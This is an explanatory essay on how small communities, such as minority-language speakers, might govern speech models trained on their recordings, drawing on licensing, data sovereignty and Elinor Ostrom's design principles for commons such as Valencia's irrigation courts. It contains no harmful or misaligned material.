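# Community governance of AI models: how small communities set and enforce rules for models trained on their data

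## What does it mean for a community to set a model's values?

Community governance of an AI model means that the people whose recordings or texts it was trained on decide how it should behave and what others may do with it. These communities are usually small, such as the speakers of a minority language or the members of a few choirs, while the developers tend to be companies or universities from elsewhere. "Values" here loosely means what the community wants the model to do or refuse, and the purposes for which the community lets people use it.

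In a hypothetical case, a community of 5,000 speakers holds 200 hours of recordings of its elders. A developer asks to use them to train a speech model that can transcribe speech and read text aloud. The community wants the tool and is inclined to agree if the developer accepts two conditions: "no surveillance" and "never imitate a named dead person's voice".

### What the developer is asking for

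The recordings would serve as training data, the examples from which a model learns without anyone writing the language's grammar or sounds into the software as rules. The developer's program repeatedly gives the model a stretch of audio, compares the model's transcript with one that a speaker has prepared, and adjusts the model so that its next transcript is a little closer.

The program adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) explains this with algebra: 2x + 5 and 4x + 7 have the same form, but because the numbers differ, the same x can give different results. A modern neural network has billions of weights, which start out random. By the end of training they hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the recordings. If the community took back its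 200 hours of recordings a year later, the model would still work as before. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026), a paper on artists' collectives and AI, therefore lists withdrawal after training as an unsolved problem.

Two hundred hours is not much data, so the developer would probably fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, rather than start from random numbers. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes how engineers fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5, a multilingual speech recogniser, for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. Several developers can also train the same model in turn. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia each trained them further into models of their own. The Copyright Office warns that the word "training" alone can obscure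 whose data was used and who did the work. A community may be negotiating with only one of the developers involved.

The community would normally put its conditions into a licence, which is a permission to use something on stated terms. An open licence gives everyone the same permission, while other licences name a particular user and purpose. A licence is enforceable if the use would be illegal without it, or if the user had to sign it before getting a copy. When the US Copyright Office reported in May 2025, the parties to dozens of American lawsuits were disputing whether AI training needs the copyright owner's permission. A signed agreement avoids much of that uncertainty, but it binds only the people who signed it.

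### Who decides by default

If the community asks for nothing, the developer decides the model's values. It picks the data and runs the training, and the larger companies also write down what they are aiming for. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI calls its Model Spec the company's public description of intended model behaviour. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company uses it in training. Microsoft also published a rulebook in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

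Developers and users also have some say in how a model behaves, within limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain. Anthropic ranks itself, the businesses that build on Claude and end users in a similar way. Neither list includes the people whose words the model learned from, unless they are also customers. OpenAI takes public comments, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many changes to them, but OpenAI's own staff approve the final text.

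Anthropic lets anyone copy its constitution for any purpose without asking. A community of 5,000 people could adopt or rewrite it, but they would gain no authority over Claude. Setting a model's behaviour requires the ability to train the model, so a document affects that behaviour only if someone with that ability uses it.

### Authority from the data

The alternative view is that the community should have the deciding voice, since the speech model can handle the language only because its members spoke it, and they will live with the results. Part of the case is how researchers have treated language communities in the past. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes a history in which researchers asked these communities for intensive labelling work and gave them little recognition or money, and no say over the models.

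The claim that a people has authority over data that come from it or describe it is usually called data sovereignty. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of AI auditing with teachers in Hawaiʻi, presents it as a concern that Indigenous communities have voiced about both owning data and controlling how the data are used. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, adds that the right belongs mainly to the group, whereas ordinary privacy law protects individuals. In the invented case, privacy law might give each elder, or each elder's family, a right in one recording, but it would give none of them a right in the sound of the language as a whole.

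Sovereignty in this sense is a claim that the law may not back. New Zealand is a centre of such efforts, yet when Kukutai was writing, the country had no Māori data sovereignty law and its Privacy Act did not recognise collective privacy. A steward therefore has to act on the claim day to day. The steward is the person or body that holds the data on the community's behalf and decides who can access it. It could be a tribal radio station, a language committee or a university archive, though an archive may have interests of its own.

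If the developer fine-tunes an existing model, most of what the model can do comes from other people's data, so the community's 200 hours probably shouldn't give it authority over everything the model does. The community has a strong claim over what the model does in the community's language and with its elders' voices, but the claim weakens the further a rule reaches beyond them. It clearly covers a ban on imitating dead elders, but would not cover a demand about how the model answers questions in English.

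### Three holds

To act on the claim, a community needs some point at which it can refuse the developer or attach conditions. The three possible points are the supply of data, access to the finished model, and the model's training and testing.

The community's leverage starts with its control of the recordings. The 200 hours sit in its archive, and the developer cannot train on them until someone hands over a copy. How much leverage this gives depends on what other data exists. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* that there are about 7,000 spoken languages and that training datasets cover only a small fraction of them well. For many of the rest, an archive like this one may be the best source. The Copyright Office found that developers also prize licensed material that their competitors cannot get. But developers routinely scrape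 whatever they can reach online, so a community that has already put its recordings on the internet has much less leverage. The community can also use this leverage only once with each developer, because the model's weights retain what it learned from the recordings.

Access concerns who can run the model afterwards. If the steward keeps the weights on its own server, outsiders can send in audio and get a transcript back without holding a copy, and the steward can refuse a user or cut one off later. This is gated access, open only to users who have been approved or have signed terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, runs its speech tools this way, under an agreement that Kukutai describes as legally binding. A steward that publishes the weights gives up this control permanently, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.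 An open-weight model's safeguards are also easier to remove.

Some arrangements fall between open and closed release. The Kenyan project kept its adapted models in private repositories, and the providers of the original speech data still set the terms for using it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing weights in tiers, based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. A community would presumably want its own permission to be one of the conditions for release.

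Community members can also help train and test the model by choosing which recordings go in, correcting transcripts, and trying it before anyone else gets it, and speakers notice things that engineers miss. In the Kenyan project, a Kalenjin reviewer confirmed that marks such as "[cs]" in the transcripts were annotators' codes rather than spoken words, and Kikuyu reviewers helped tell corrupted spelling from genuine accents. The project's write-up notes that this was no substitute for broad community governance, which seems right, since advising on spelling gives less control than voting on what the model may do. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, goes further and proposes that auditors test models in environments the community controls, so that it doesn't have to send its test recordings away.

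Few communities seem to have all three kinds of control. Perry and colleagues looked at artists' trusts and cooperatives and found that creators had real control over where their files were stored and on what terms they were shared, but not over the resulting models. Their clearest case is the Choral Data Trust, which the Serpentine gallery set up with 15 British choirs to build a dataset for an exhibition. The trust appointed a data steward, took legal advice and obtained the choirs' consent to training. The choirs still do not decide who may adapt the resulting model, how it is shared, or what happens to it now that the exhibition is over. These cases come from the arts, and Te Hiku Media has kept control of access, so the gap is not inevitable. It may still be common, because lawyers know how to license a recording, while Perry and colleagues find that artists who want to share a trained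 model on their own terms lack even the vocabulary to state them.

### Rules for people and rules for the model

The invented community's two conditions are different kinds of rule. "No surveillance" is a use restriction, which limits what people may do with the data or the model. "Never imitate a named dead person's voice" is a behavioural norm, which governs what the model itself says, does or refuses.

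Suppose a police contractor uses the model to transcribe tapped phone calls. It transcribes them accurately, just as it does when a teacher wants subtitles for a lesson. An inspector who looked only at the model would find nothing wrong, because the breach lies in who is using it and why. Now suppose an approved user, who is not spying on anyone, asks the model to read her children a story in the voice of their great-grandfather, whom she names. If the model produces the voice, its output breaks the norm, though she may not have known the norm existed.

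OpenAI separates the two in the same way. Its Model Spec covers how the model should behave, and its usage policies cover what people may do with its products.

A community can turn some use restrictions into norms, for instance by having the model refuse to help with surveillance when a user announces that purpose. But the model has only the current exchange to go on, and rarely has information about the user's wider situation or what happens to the output afterwards, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own systems. Audio from a wiretap can sound much like a conversation recorded at a kitchen table. Turning a norm into a use restriction is easier, since a licence can forbid users to request a dead elder's voice as well as oblige the developer to build a model that refuses. Those terms still depend on users following the ban in good faith and on the training having taught the model to refuse.

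Even after training, a model may well not follow a community's norm. To enforce a prohibition, a developer has to train the model to refuse or add other software to catch the request, because it cannot write the rule directly into the weights. OpenAI admits that its released models do not fully follow the Model Spec, partly because no training can cover every situation and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A small community has no grounds to expect better from a developer with fewer resources, though the community's norm is also far narrower than the Model Spec.

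The two kinds of rule also depend on different forms of control. A use restriction requires control over access to the model, because someone has to know who the users are. A behavioural norm requires a role in training and testing. Control over the supply of data enforces neither rule by itself, but the community can use it to negotiate for the other two forms of control, and should do so before the recordings leave the archive.

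### Four tasks

Any such scheme has to do four things. The first is to handle consent. Someone must be able to give or refuse consent for the 5,000, including the families of elders who have died and speakers who never made a recording but whose language the model will use. Asking each contributor separately does not settle this. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi and Berjon (2026) argue that individual consent is sometimes impossible to collect and that the harms of data use often fall on groups. They propose assemblies that would give or refuse collective consent, meaning permission that a group grants through its own procedure.

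The next step is to write the rules. People in the community may know what would offend an elder's family without ever having had to write it down, but a developer needs written rules to follow. *Terms of Care* (2026) explores with disability communities how they can turn shared norms into enforceable licence terms. Even the invented norm needs revision, because it does not cover an unnamed voice that every listener recognises, or an elder who is alive today and dies next year.

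Monitoring for violations works differently for the two kinds of rule. To check the ban on surveillance, the steward has to learn what users are doing from access records or reports of abuse. The steward can check the ban on imitation by testing the model directly, asking it in as many ways as possible to imitate the voices of dead elders, if the steward still has access to the version people are using.

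The last task is sanctioning breaches. Sanctions can start with a warning or a short suspension and rise to loss of access or a lawsuit. Most of these sanctions work only if the steward still has something to withhold. If the developer has published the weights, the steward can no longer cut off access, and the community can only go to court, publicize the breach, or withhold any recordings it has not yet handed over.

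## When do communities govern a shared resource well?

People who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal also have to agree on rules, watch for breaches and decide how to respond. Much of what researchers know about self-government by small communities comes from comparing villages that have managed this for centuries with villages that ruined what they shared.

### The open pasture

The American biologist Garrett Hardin was the best-known pessimist about communities governing shared resources. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he imagined "a pasture open to all" on which each herder decides how many cattle to keep. A herder who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from it, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing, because all the herders share that damage.

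Suppose ten herders use the pasture and an extra cow earns its owner £100. The cow eats grass that the other animals needed, which costs the ten herders £150, or £15 each. The owner gains £85, but the group loses £50. The other nine herders have the same incentive to add a cow. If all ten do, each earns £100 and loses £150, ending up £50 poorer than if nobody had added one. But a herder who held back while the other nine went ahead would lose even more, £135. Each of them therefore adds a cow, and then has the same reason to add another.

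Hardin saw two solutions for the herders, which were to divide the land into private property or to accept "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. That phrase seems to allow for a village that sets and enforces its own rules. Many of the policy writers who took up his argument ignored this possibility and recommended either private ownership or state control.

### Members and rules

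In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, accepted that herders who share a pasture each have an incentive to overgraze it, but she argued that they can sometimes prevent this. Her work on shared resources later won her a Nobel prize in economics.

Her version of the pasture has two herders. If both limit their herds, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they can sell, each earns nothing. If only one limits their herd, that herder loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, but if both act on this, both earn nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

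The usual remedy is an outside authority that fines overgrazers. A fine of 2 units would be enough here, because a herder who cheated on a restrained neighbour would then earn 9 units instead of 11, less than the 10 from holding back. This assumes an inspector who never makes mistakes. If the inspector misses more than half of the cheats, overgrazing is again more profitable, and an inspector who sometimes fines honest herders has to catch even more of the cheats. Ostrom thought such mistakes were common, since a distant agency rarely knows the land or its users well enough. The herders may know both, and they could talk, agree on limits and pay someone to enforce the agreement, but the model leaves those options out.

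Hardin's pasture is an example of open access, in which anyone may enter and no rule limits what they take. But many real commons have a fixed membership and detailed rules. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), later research on the commons set out to correct the error of treating all shared ownership as open access.

The error has had practical consequences in Nepal, where the government nationalised the forests to protect them and disrupted the control that villages already had. Villagers who believed they had lost their forests began to overuse them. In 1978 the government started to hand forest back to the villages, and Ostrom reports encouraging results for tree cover.

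She thought Hardin's model was right in some cases. It fits the collapse of the Antarctic blue whale fishery, for example, where the users did not trust one another and had no way to make or enforce an agreement. It fits much less well when the users are neighbours.

The resources in question are common-pool resources, which Ostrom defines by two properties in *Reformulating the Commons*. It is difficult to keep people out, and what one person takes is no longer there for anyone else, which economists call subtractability. A fishing ground has both properties, because boats can reach it from many directions and two crews cannot land the same fish. A weather forecast has only the first, since any number of people can use it without using it up. Garrido-Merchán extends the idea to AI data and models, although copying a dataset does not diminish it.

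Each property creates a problem for the users. Because a canal is hard to fence off, someone who never helps repair it may still get water, so the others have less reason to help. Because the water is subtractable, users at the top of the canal can leave too little for those at the bottom. A community has to limit what people take and get them to contribute to the upkeep.

### Eight design principles

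Ostrom gathered other researchers' field studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. She included only renewable resources that lay within one country and had between 50 and 15,000 users who depended on them for much of their income. The rules in the cases that had lasted varied so much that no particular rule could explain their success, but they shared more general features, which she called design principles. There are eight, and the last applies only to larger systems.

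1. The limits of the resource are clear, and so is the list of people who may use it. In the Japanese mountain villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, rights to the common land belonged to households, and a household could not split in two without the village's permission.
2. The rules on taking suit local conditions and match what people have to put in. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule of 1517 barred families from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Families with more cows on the pasture also owed more work on its paths and walls.
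3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. In the *zanjeras*, irrigation associations in the northern Philippines, each founding member received a share that carried one vote.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, draw lots for fishing sites and move along by one site every day. Anyone who sneaks into a good spot will meet the person whose turn it is.
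5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. A guard in the Japanese villages could settle an occasional breach by demanding cash or some sake, while the worst offenders risked ostracism or banishment.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. A water court in Valencia, Spain, has met for centuries on Thursdays outside the cathedral, where it hears cases without lawyers and decides them on the spot.
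7. The government does not challenge the community's right to make its own rules. Fishers at Port Lameron Harbour in Canada lacked this protection. They had divided up their waters among themselves, but federal officials regarded the whole coast as open access and imposed their own licences.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small bodies run their own affairs and join larger ones for work they cannot do alone. Nine *zanjeras* share a 100-metre dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys every rainy season. They rebuild it together, but each keeps its own finances.

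The Swiss and Japanese villagers kept some land in common even though they were familiar with private ownership. In Törbel, families privately owned their fields, gardens and vineyards for centuries while sharing the high pasture and the forest. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom draws on, argued that shared ownership suits land that has low, unreliable yields per hectare and is useful only in large pieces.

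### From rule to fine in Valencia

The Spanish irrigation systems show how several of the principles work together. In May 1435, 84 farmers who took water from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve written rules, many of which were already old customs. The region gets little rain, and farmers sometimes fought over water.

When water was short, it passed from farm to farm in a fixed order, from the head of the canal to the tail. On their turn, farmers could open the gate and take as much as their crops needed without wasting any. Anyone who was not ready had to wait for the next round. So the farmers knew their place in the order but not when the water would arrive, and those near the end could see it going into other people's fields while their own dried out.

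The same rule made cheating easy to see. A farmer who expected the water soon would be working near the canal and would notice if the neighbour upstream kept the gate open too long. The neighbour would notice anyone who opened a gate early, and neither had to make a special trip to check. The canal also had paid guards, who answered to a syndic elected by the farmers. The syndic had to farm land on the same canal and could lose the job for sharing out the water unfairly. Farmers could take a complaint about a neighbour, a guard or the syndic to the Thursday court. The syndics of seven canals made up the court, and the one whose canal was in dispute took no part in the decision.

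Detailed records of fines survive from Castellón, which ran its irrigation in a similar way. The historian Thomas Glick found 441 fines recorded for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and other farmers the rest. In 42 per cent of cases, someone had tried to take water out of turn or without any right to it. Most of the others concerned careless damage, such as flooding a road. The fines were a few pennies at most, and officials seem to have adjusted them to the gravity of the offence and what the person could afford. The accuser received a third of each fine. About two-thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once that year.

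Ostrom used these records to estimate how often farmers stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If each had a turn every two weeks, there were about 25,000 opportunities for theft a year. The records show roughly 200 thefts a year, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be just over 3 per cent. These figures are rough, and nobody can know how many thefts the guards missed. But about a third of the farmers would have had a run-in with a guard in any year, so the low rate is unlikely to be due to a lack of monitoring.

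### Why a small fine can be enough

Water for a dying crop must have been worth more to a farmer than the few pennies they could be fined for stealing it. If the fines helped keep theft down, the amount can't have been the only reason.

Ostrom's explanation draws on the work of the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers pay without being forced, but only as long as they believe that others are paying too and that the state will go after those who don't. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. A farmer on a canal makes a similar promise to wait their turn for water if most of the others do, because nobody wants to be the only one waiting.

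To keep such a promise, people need to know what the others are doing, and fines help them find out. A fine shows the offender that the guards are watching and would probably catch a neighbour who tried the same thing. Everyone else hears about it and learns that cheats are caught. The offender also loses some reputation, which matters a good deal where the same families expect to farm side by side for generations. A fine of a few pennies can do all this about as well as a large one.

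A large fine can also make someone who usually keeps the rules, but broke one in an emergency, resentful and less willing to cooperate. A guard in the Japanese village of Hirano once found thirty people on the closed common, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable plots because they thought the headman had set the opening date too late to save the crop. The village had them pay their fine as a donation to the local school.

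Penalties have to be able to rise, because if people get away with repeated breaches, others start to break the rules too. Some breaches are also too harmful to tolerate even once. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, one broken dike could have deprived other farmers of water, and even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

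### Evidence from the laboratory

Old records of fines cannot show whether the fines, the meetings or something else kept people honest. Experimenters can separate these by giving people a shared resource in a laboratory and changing one condition at a time. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested agreements (the covenants) and penalties (the sword) this way. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not punish anyone. Others could punish one another repeatedly but could not talk. A third set talked once and then had repeated chances to punish. Political theorists often assumed that people would not keep such agreements without an outside enforcer. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner concluded that they can, as the paper's subtitle, *Self-Governance Is Possible*, indicates.

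According to *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman, 2014), a major thesis of this line of work is that conversation is a powerful tool for managing a commons, even when nothing binds people to what they say. Conversation may be enough to let them manage the resource efficiently without an outside regulator.

The case for penalties is weaker. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, point out that earlier experiments in which punishment increased cooperation had used simple games with linear costs and benefits. In their more realistic, nonlinear game, punishment increased neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not players could also make agreements. Informal agreements did significantly better, and Cason and Gangadharan concluded that punishment by other players was unnecessary.

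This fits poorly with the fifth principle. Players punishing one another in a laboratory differ greatly from an elected syndic enforcing a rule that the farmers approved, and a few sessions cannot reproduce a lifelong reputation. Still, the experiments give a community more reason to work on reaching an agreement than on designing punishments.

### Did the principles cause the survival?

The main criticism of the eight principles is that Ostrom derived them by looking for common features in cases she had chosen because they lasted. Those cases alone can't show whether communities that failed had the same features.

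In reply, Ostrom looked at failures as well. She scored 14 cases or groups of cases on her design principles and judged six of them robust, three fragile and five failures. The robust ones met every principle that applied to them, although Alicante in Spain had twice lost its independence from the government for long periods. None of the failures met more than three principles. Two Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, met none, and their fishers went on competing away the profits. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, likewise describes the principles as usually absent where shared management has failed.

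The comparison answers part of the criticism by showing that the failures did not have the same features as the survivors, which a study of survivors alone could not have done. But Ostrom knew how each case had turned out when she scored it, and most of the robust cases were the ones she had derived the principles from. The number of principles a community meets also does not fully determine how well it does. Alanya's fishery, which was working but fragile, clearly met three, the same number as the groundwater users of the Mojave desert in California, whom she counted as a failure. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since neighbours who already get on well will find it easier to elect guards and run a court.

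Places that changed their rules offer better evidence. Landowners and water companies around Los Angeles were pumping three underground basins faster than was safe. They had courts that could settle disputes and a recognised right to organise, but met none of the other six principles. They began with a small voluntary association that collected facts about the water, then negotiated limits on pumping and built larger bodies on top. Their new arrangements met all eight principles and had lasted 30 to 40 years when Ostrom was writing. The Mojave users had the same legal system but tried to settle the rights to 15 basins and an underground river at once, through a single very large body, and did not succeed. The comparison isn't proof, because the two areas differed in other ways, but around Los Angeles the new rules did come before the improvement.

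Group size explains less than one might expect. About 200 fishers at Mawelle in Sri Lanka had similar interests and expected to stay, but they could not stop too many people from fishing. Some of the Spanish irrigation systems had more than 13,000 farmers and survived, partly because farmers first organised along the small canals they shared.

In 1990 Ostrom called her list of eight principles "still quite speculative" and would not say that a community needs every one. The communities whose institutions survived also had advantages that are not on the list. Their populations were stable, and people expected their grandchildren to inherit the same land. No great differences of wealth, skill or ethnicity divided them. Nearly everyone who could break the rules lived close to the people who would suffer for it. A community that has to deal with strangers far away could adopt all eight principles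 and still lack that closeness between rule-breakers and the people they harm.

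## Is language data a shared resource of that kind?

The obvious objection is that nobody can use up a recording the way fishing crews can use up fish. However many developers copy the invented community's 200 hours of elders' speech, the archive still holds all 200 hours. Thomas Jefferson, whom Levine quotes, made the same point about ideas by describing a person who lights a candle from a neighbour's without leaving the neighbour in the dark. The economist Coyle (2020), in *Common governance of data*, concludes that "commons" is only a metaphor when applied to data. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the analogy with seas and rivers but thinks the difference is fundamental.

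A common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense has to be both hard to keep people from using and possible to use up. Recordings on a steward's own server are neither, since a password keeps people out and copying doesn't use the recordings up. Economists call this a club good, and a journal subscription is another example. If the steward posts the recordings on the public web, they become a public good, because it is hard to keep anyone out and copying still doesn't use them up. They are not a common-pool resource in either case, so if the eight principles apply to them, it must be because something other than the recordings can run short.

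### What can run short

Ostrom worked on this problem with Charlotte Hess, a librarian at Indiana University. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) agree that most knowledge is not used up and that it usually gains value as more people share it. They therefore define a commons more loosely, as any shared resource vulnerable to social dilemmas such as free riding. They divide knowledge into ideas, the artifacts that express them (books, files, recordings) and the facilities that store the artifacts. Any number of people can use an idea at once, and usually a digital file too, but a library or a server has limits and someone has to maintain it.

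The equivalent distinction in natural resources is between the fishing ground and the fish. Recordings correspond to the fish, and the fishing ground corresponds to whatever keeps producing usable recordings, mainly speakers willing to be recorded and people who maintain the archive.

Contributors' trust is the best candidate for something that developers can use up. The political scientist Priscilla Regan argued in 2002 that personal information degrades through overuse, because people who resent what others do with it withdraw or give incomplete answers. Suppose 40 families each record half an hour a year for the invented archive, for a total of 20 hours. If a developer then breaks its promise and sells a copy of a dead elder's voice, and ten families stop contributing, the archive grows by only 15 hours a year. As with the extra cow on Hardin's pasture, the loss falls mainly on others.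 Later developers and the community's own school get fewer new recordings, while the developer that caused the loss already has its copy of the earlier ones.

A fair objection is that only trust has declined, and the old recordings are as good as ever. This is hard to answer for a closed collection from a language with no living speakers. But a living language keeps acquiring new words and accents, so an archive that stops growing becomes a worse source for a speech model. The argument also depends on how many families would stop contributing, which in this example is a guess.

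Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, used Ostrom's principles to examine three projects that share, respectively, road images for self-driving cars, alarm data from a European research facility, and Swedish job adverts. They compared these with earlier studies of Wikipedia and of Drupal, a web-publishing system built by volunteers. The people running the three projects were mostly trying to attract more use and more contributions, whereas fishers have to limit their catch. But the projects could run out of the labour and computing needed to maintain the data. Without upkeep, training data can become invalid, users leave, and the data deteriorate further.

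If the invented archive's only archivist works 20 hours a week, and a developer's questions about spelling and file formats take up 15 of them, only five are left for correcting transcripts and helping the school. A steward can deal with much of this problem by charging for the archivist's time.

Whether more use is welcome depends on the resource. Hess and Ostrom describe university repositories, online collections of academics' papers, whose main problem is that too few people use them or contribute. A year after the University of Kansas endorsed open access, its repository held only about 650 records. Hess and Ostrom say that outside readers improve a repository by using it, so these readers are not free riders. A language archive can also have too few deposits, but an outsider who copies an elder's voice does not improve the archive.

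The written language online can also become less reliable. Hess and Ostrom list pollution among the typical threats to shared knowledge. Suppose the community's language has 1,000 web pages, all by fluent speakers, and a developer's poor translation tool adds 4,000 pages full of mistakes. Four in five pages now mislead learners, and the next developer to scrape the web will train on them. This is the closest match to Hardin's pasture, because anyone can publish in the language and each bad page makes the whole a little worse for everyone. It is also the loss a steward can do least about, because the steward controls an archive and not the web.

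The last candidate is local firms' chance to reach the market first. In *NOODL*, a study of a licence for African language data, Tarkowski (2026) argues that large companies can combine an open dataset with their other data and launch a product before local firms can build one. Only one company can be first, so one user of the data can lose from another's use even when both have identical files. But the local firm's loss is a business opportunity, and speakers may prefer a good foreign tool now to a local one in five years. A community with no firm that wants to build such a tool loses little in this way.

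### Two meanings of "data commons"

The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg count a resource as a commons if a group governs it together, whatever its characteristics, including whether it can be depleted. Ostrom, by contrast, began with the nature of the resource and asked which institutions suited it. Researchers using the three scholars' approach, called Governing Knowledge Commons, ask the same questions about each case, such as who contributes, how open the resource is, how the group decided who belongs, and what came of the arrangement.

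The invented archive would meet the definition once its speakers ran it together. But the definition is so broad that it gives no reason to expect an archive run by its speakers to do better than one run by a university. Van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia (2024) describe the approach in *Data commons* as relatively agnostic about which norms a group adopts. The approach is more useful for comparing archives than for designing one.

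Purtova, in *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*, separates two claims that people make when they call data a commons. The factual claim is that data are a common-pool resource, which depends on whether people can be kept out and whether use depletes the data. The moral and political claim is that people ought to hold data in common instead of leaving them to a few technology companies. Ostrom's principles are findings about common-pool resources, so Purtova says it "is not correct" for writers who make the moral claim to adopt the principles as if they followed from it. Some principles may still apply to a limited extent, because both kinds of commons require people to cooperate.

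A community's claim to decide what happens to its elders' voices is mostly moral, and would be just as strong if copying depleted nothing. Ostrom's principles cannot justify that claim, but they may help the community organise itself, particularly where trust and labour can run short. Hess and Ostrom themselves pointed out that the principles came from small, homogeneous systems, and called their application to knowledge "a question for further research".

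### The eight principles applied

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns the principles into questions for people who run a shared dataset. The guide, from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ostrom Workshop, also covers money, contributors' time and behaviour on community forums, since a group can quarrel over any of these.

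Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy goes beyond datasets, applying the eight principles to five layers of AI (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy). He rates how far existing institutions have developed each of the 40 combinations. The ratings are his own reading of published examples, and he calls them a map, not a measurement. He finds that data is the most evenly developed layer and graduated sanctions are the least developed principle.

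For the invented community's archive, and for a speech model trained on it, the principles work out roughly as follows.

| Principle | What it requires of the dataset | What it requires of the trained model | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits | A list of the recordings and of who may add to them, use them or decide about them | A list of who holds the weights, and a rule on whether fine-tuned versions count as the same model | Yes for the dataset; for the model, only while the steward knows who has copies |
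| Rules that fit local conditions | Different terms for different material, and some return to the people who contribute | Terms that suit each use, with users giving something back | Partly, because no natural yield sets a limit on use |
| A say for those affected | Speakers can change the terms for future users | Speakers can have the model changed after its release | Yes for future copies of the data; for the model, only if someone will retrain or filter it |
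| Monitoring | Access records, and checks on the quality of recordings and transcripts | Tests of the model, and records of who uses it | Yes on the steward's own server; poorly anywhere else |
| Graduated sanctions | Warnings, then suspension, then no further recordings | Warnings, then limits on use, then loss of access | Weakly, because a user with a full copy has little to lose |
| Cheap, quick dispute settlement | A local panel for disputes among contributors, users and the steward | A panel that can decide whether an output broke a norm | Yes among members; with outsiders, only if they agree to it |
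| Freedom from government interference | Law that lets the group hold data and set terms | Law that makes those terms binding on people who obtain the model later | It depends on the country |
| Nested bodies | Separate archives that share hosting or legal help | A joint body for all the communities whose data went into one model | Yes, and a model that combines many languages makes it more necessary |

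The first principle is easier to apply if the steward treats ownership as a bundle of separate rights. Hess and Ostrom list seven for digital collections: to enter the collection, contribute to it, take copies, remove one's own work, manage the collection, decide who else may use it, and sell or lease some of these rights. An elder's family could have the right to add and remove recordings, and a teacher the right to listen. A developer could be allowed to copy recordings for training but not to pass them on. The right to remove a recording is much less useful once a developer has trained a model on it.

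The principle that rules should fit local conditions applies less fully to language data. Törbel could limit each family's cows to the number it could feed in winter, but a community has no comparable figure for how many developers may train on its archive, so any limit would be arbitrary. Terms have to depend on what the material is and what a user wants to do with it. Linåker and Runeson found that organisations in their three cases also adjusted the data themselves before sharing it, for instance by releasing only older data, removing sensitive fields or keeping some of it within the group. A steward could similarly cut names from recordings or hold back ceremonial speech.

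Most of the principles suit the dataset better than the model. Garrido-Merchán argues that others can enclose a shared resource again at any layer its community does not govern. He proposes combining institutions across layers, such as a data cooperative working with a public computing centre. That seems sensible, but it is a lot to ask of a community of 5,000 speakers.

### Neighbours and strangers

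Language data differs most from a shared canal or pasture in who breaks the rules. In Valencia or Törbel, rule-breakers were usually people who would need the same canal or pasture the next year, among the same families. A foreign developer can copy the data and never deal with the community again.

In Ostrom's example of two herders, one who overgrazes while the other shows restraint earns 11 units that season instead of 10. Suppose the neighbour responds by overgrazing too, so that both earn nothing from then on. Over ten seasons, a herder earns 100 units if both show restraint, but only 11 by overgrazing in the first season. A herder who is leaving after one season, however, does better by overgrazing. The developer with a copy of the recordings is in the same position as the herder who is leaving.

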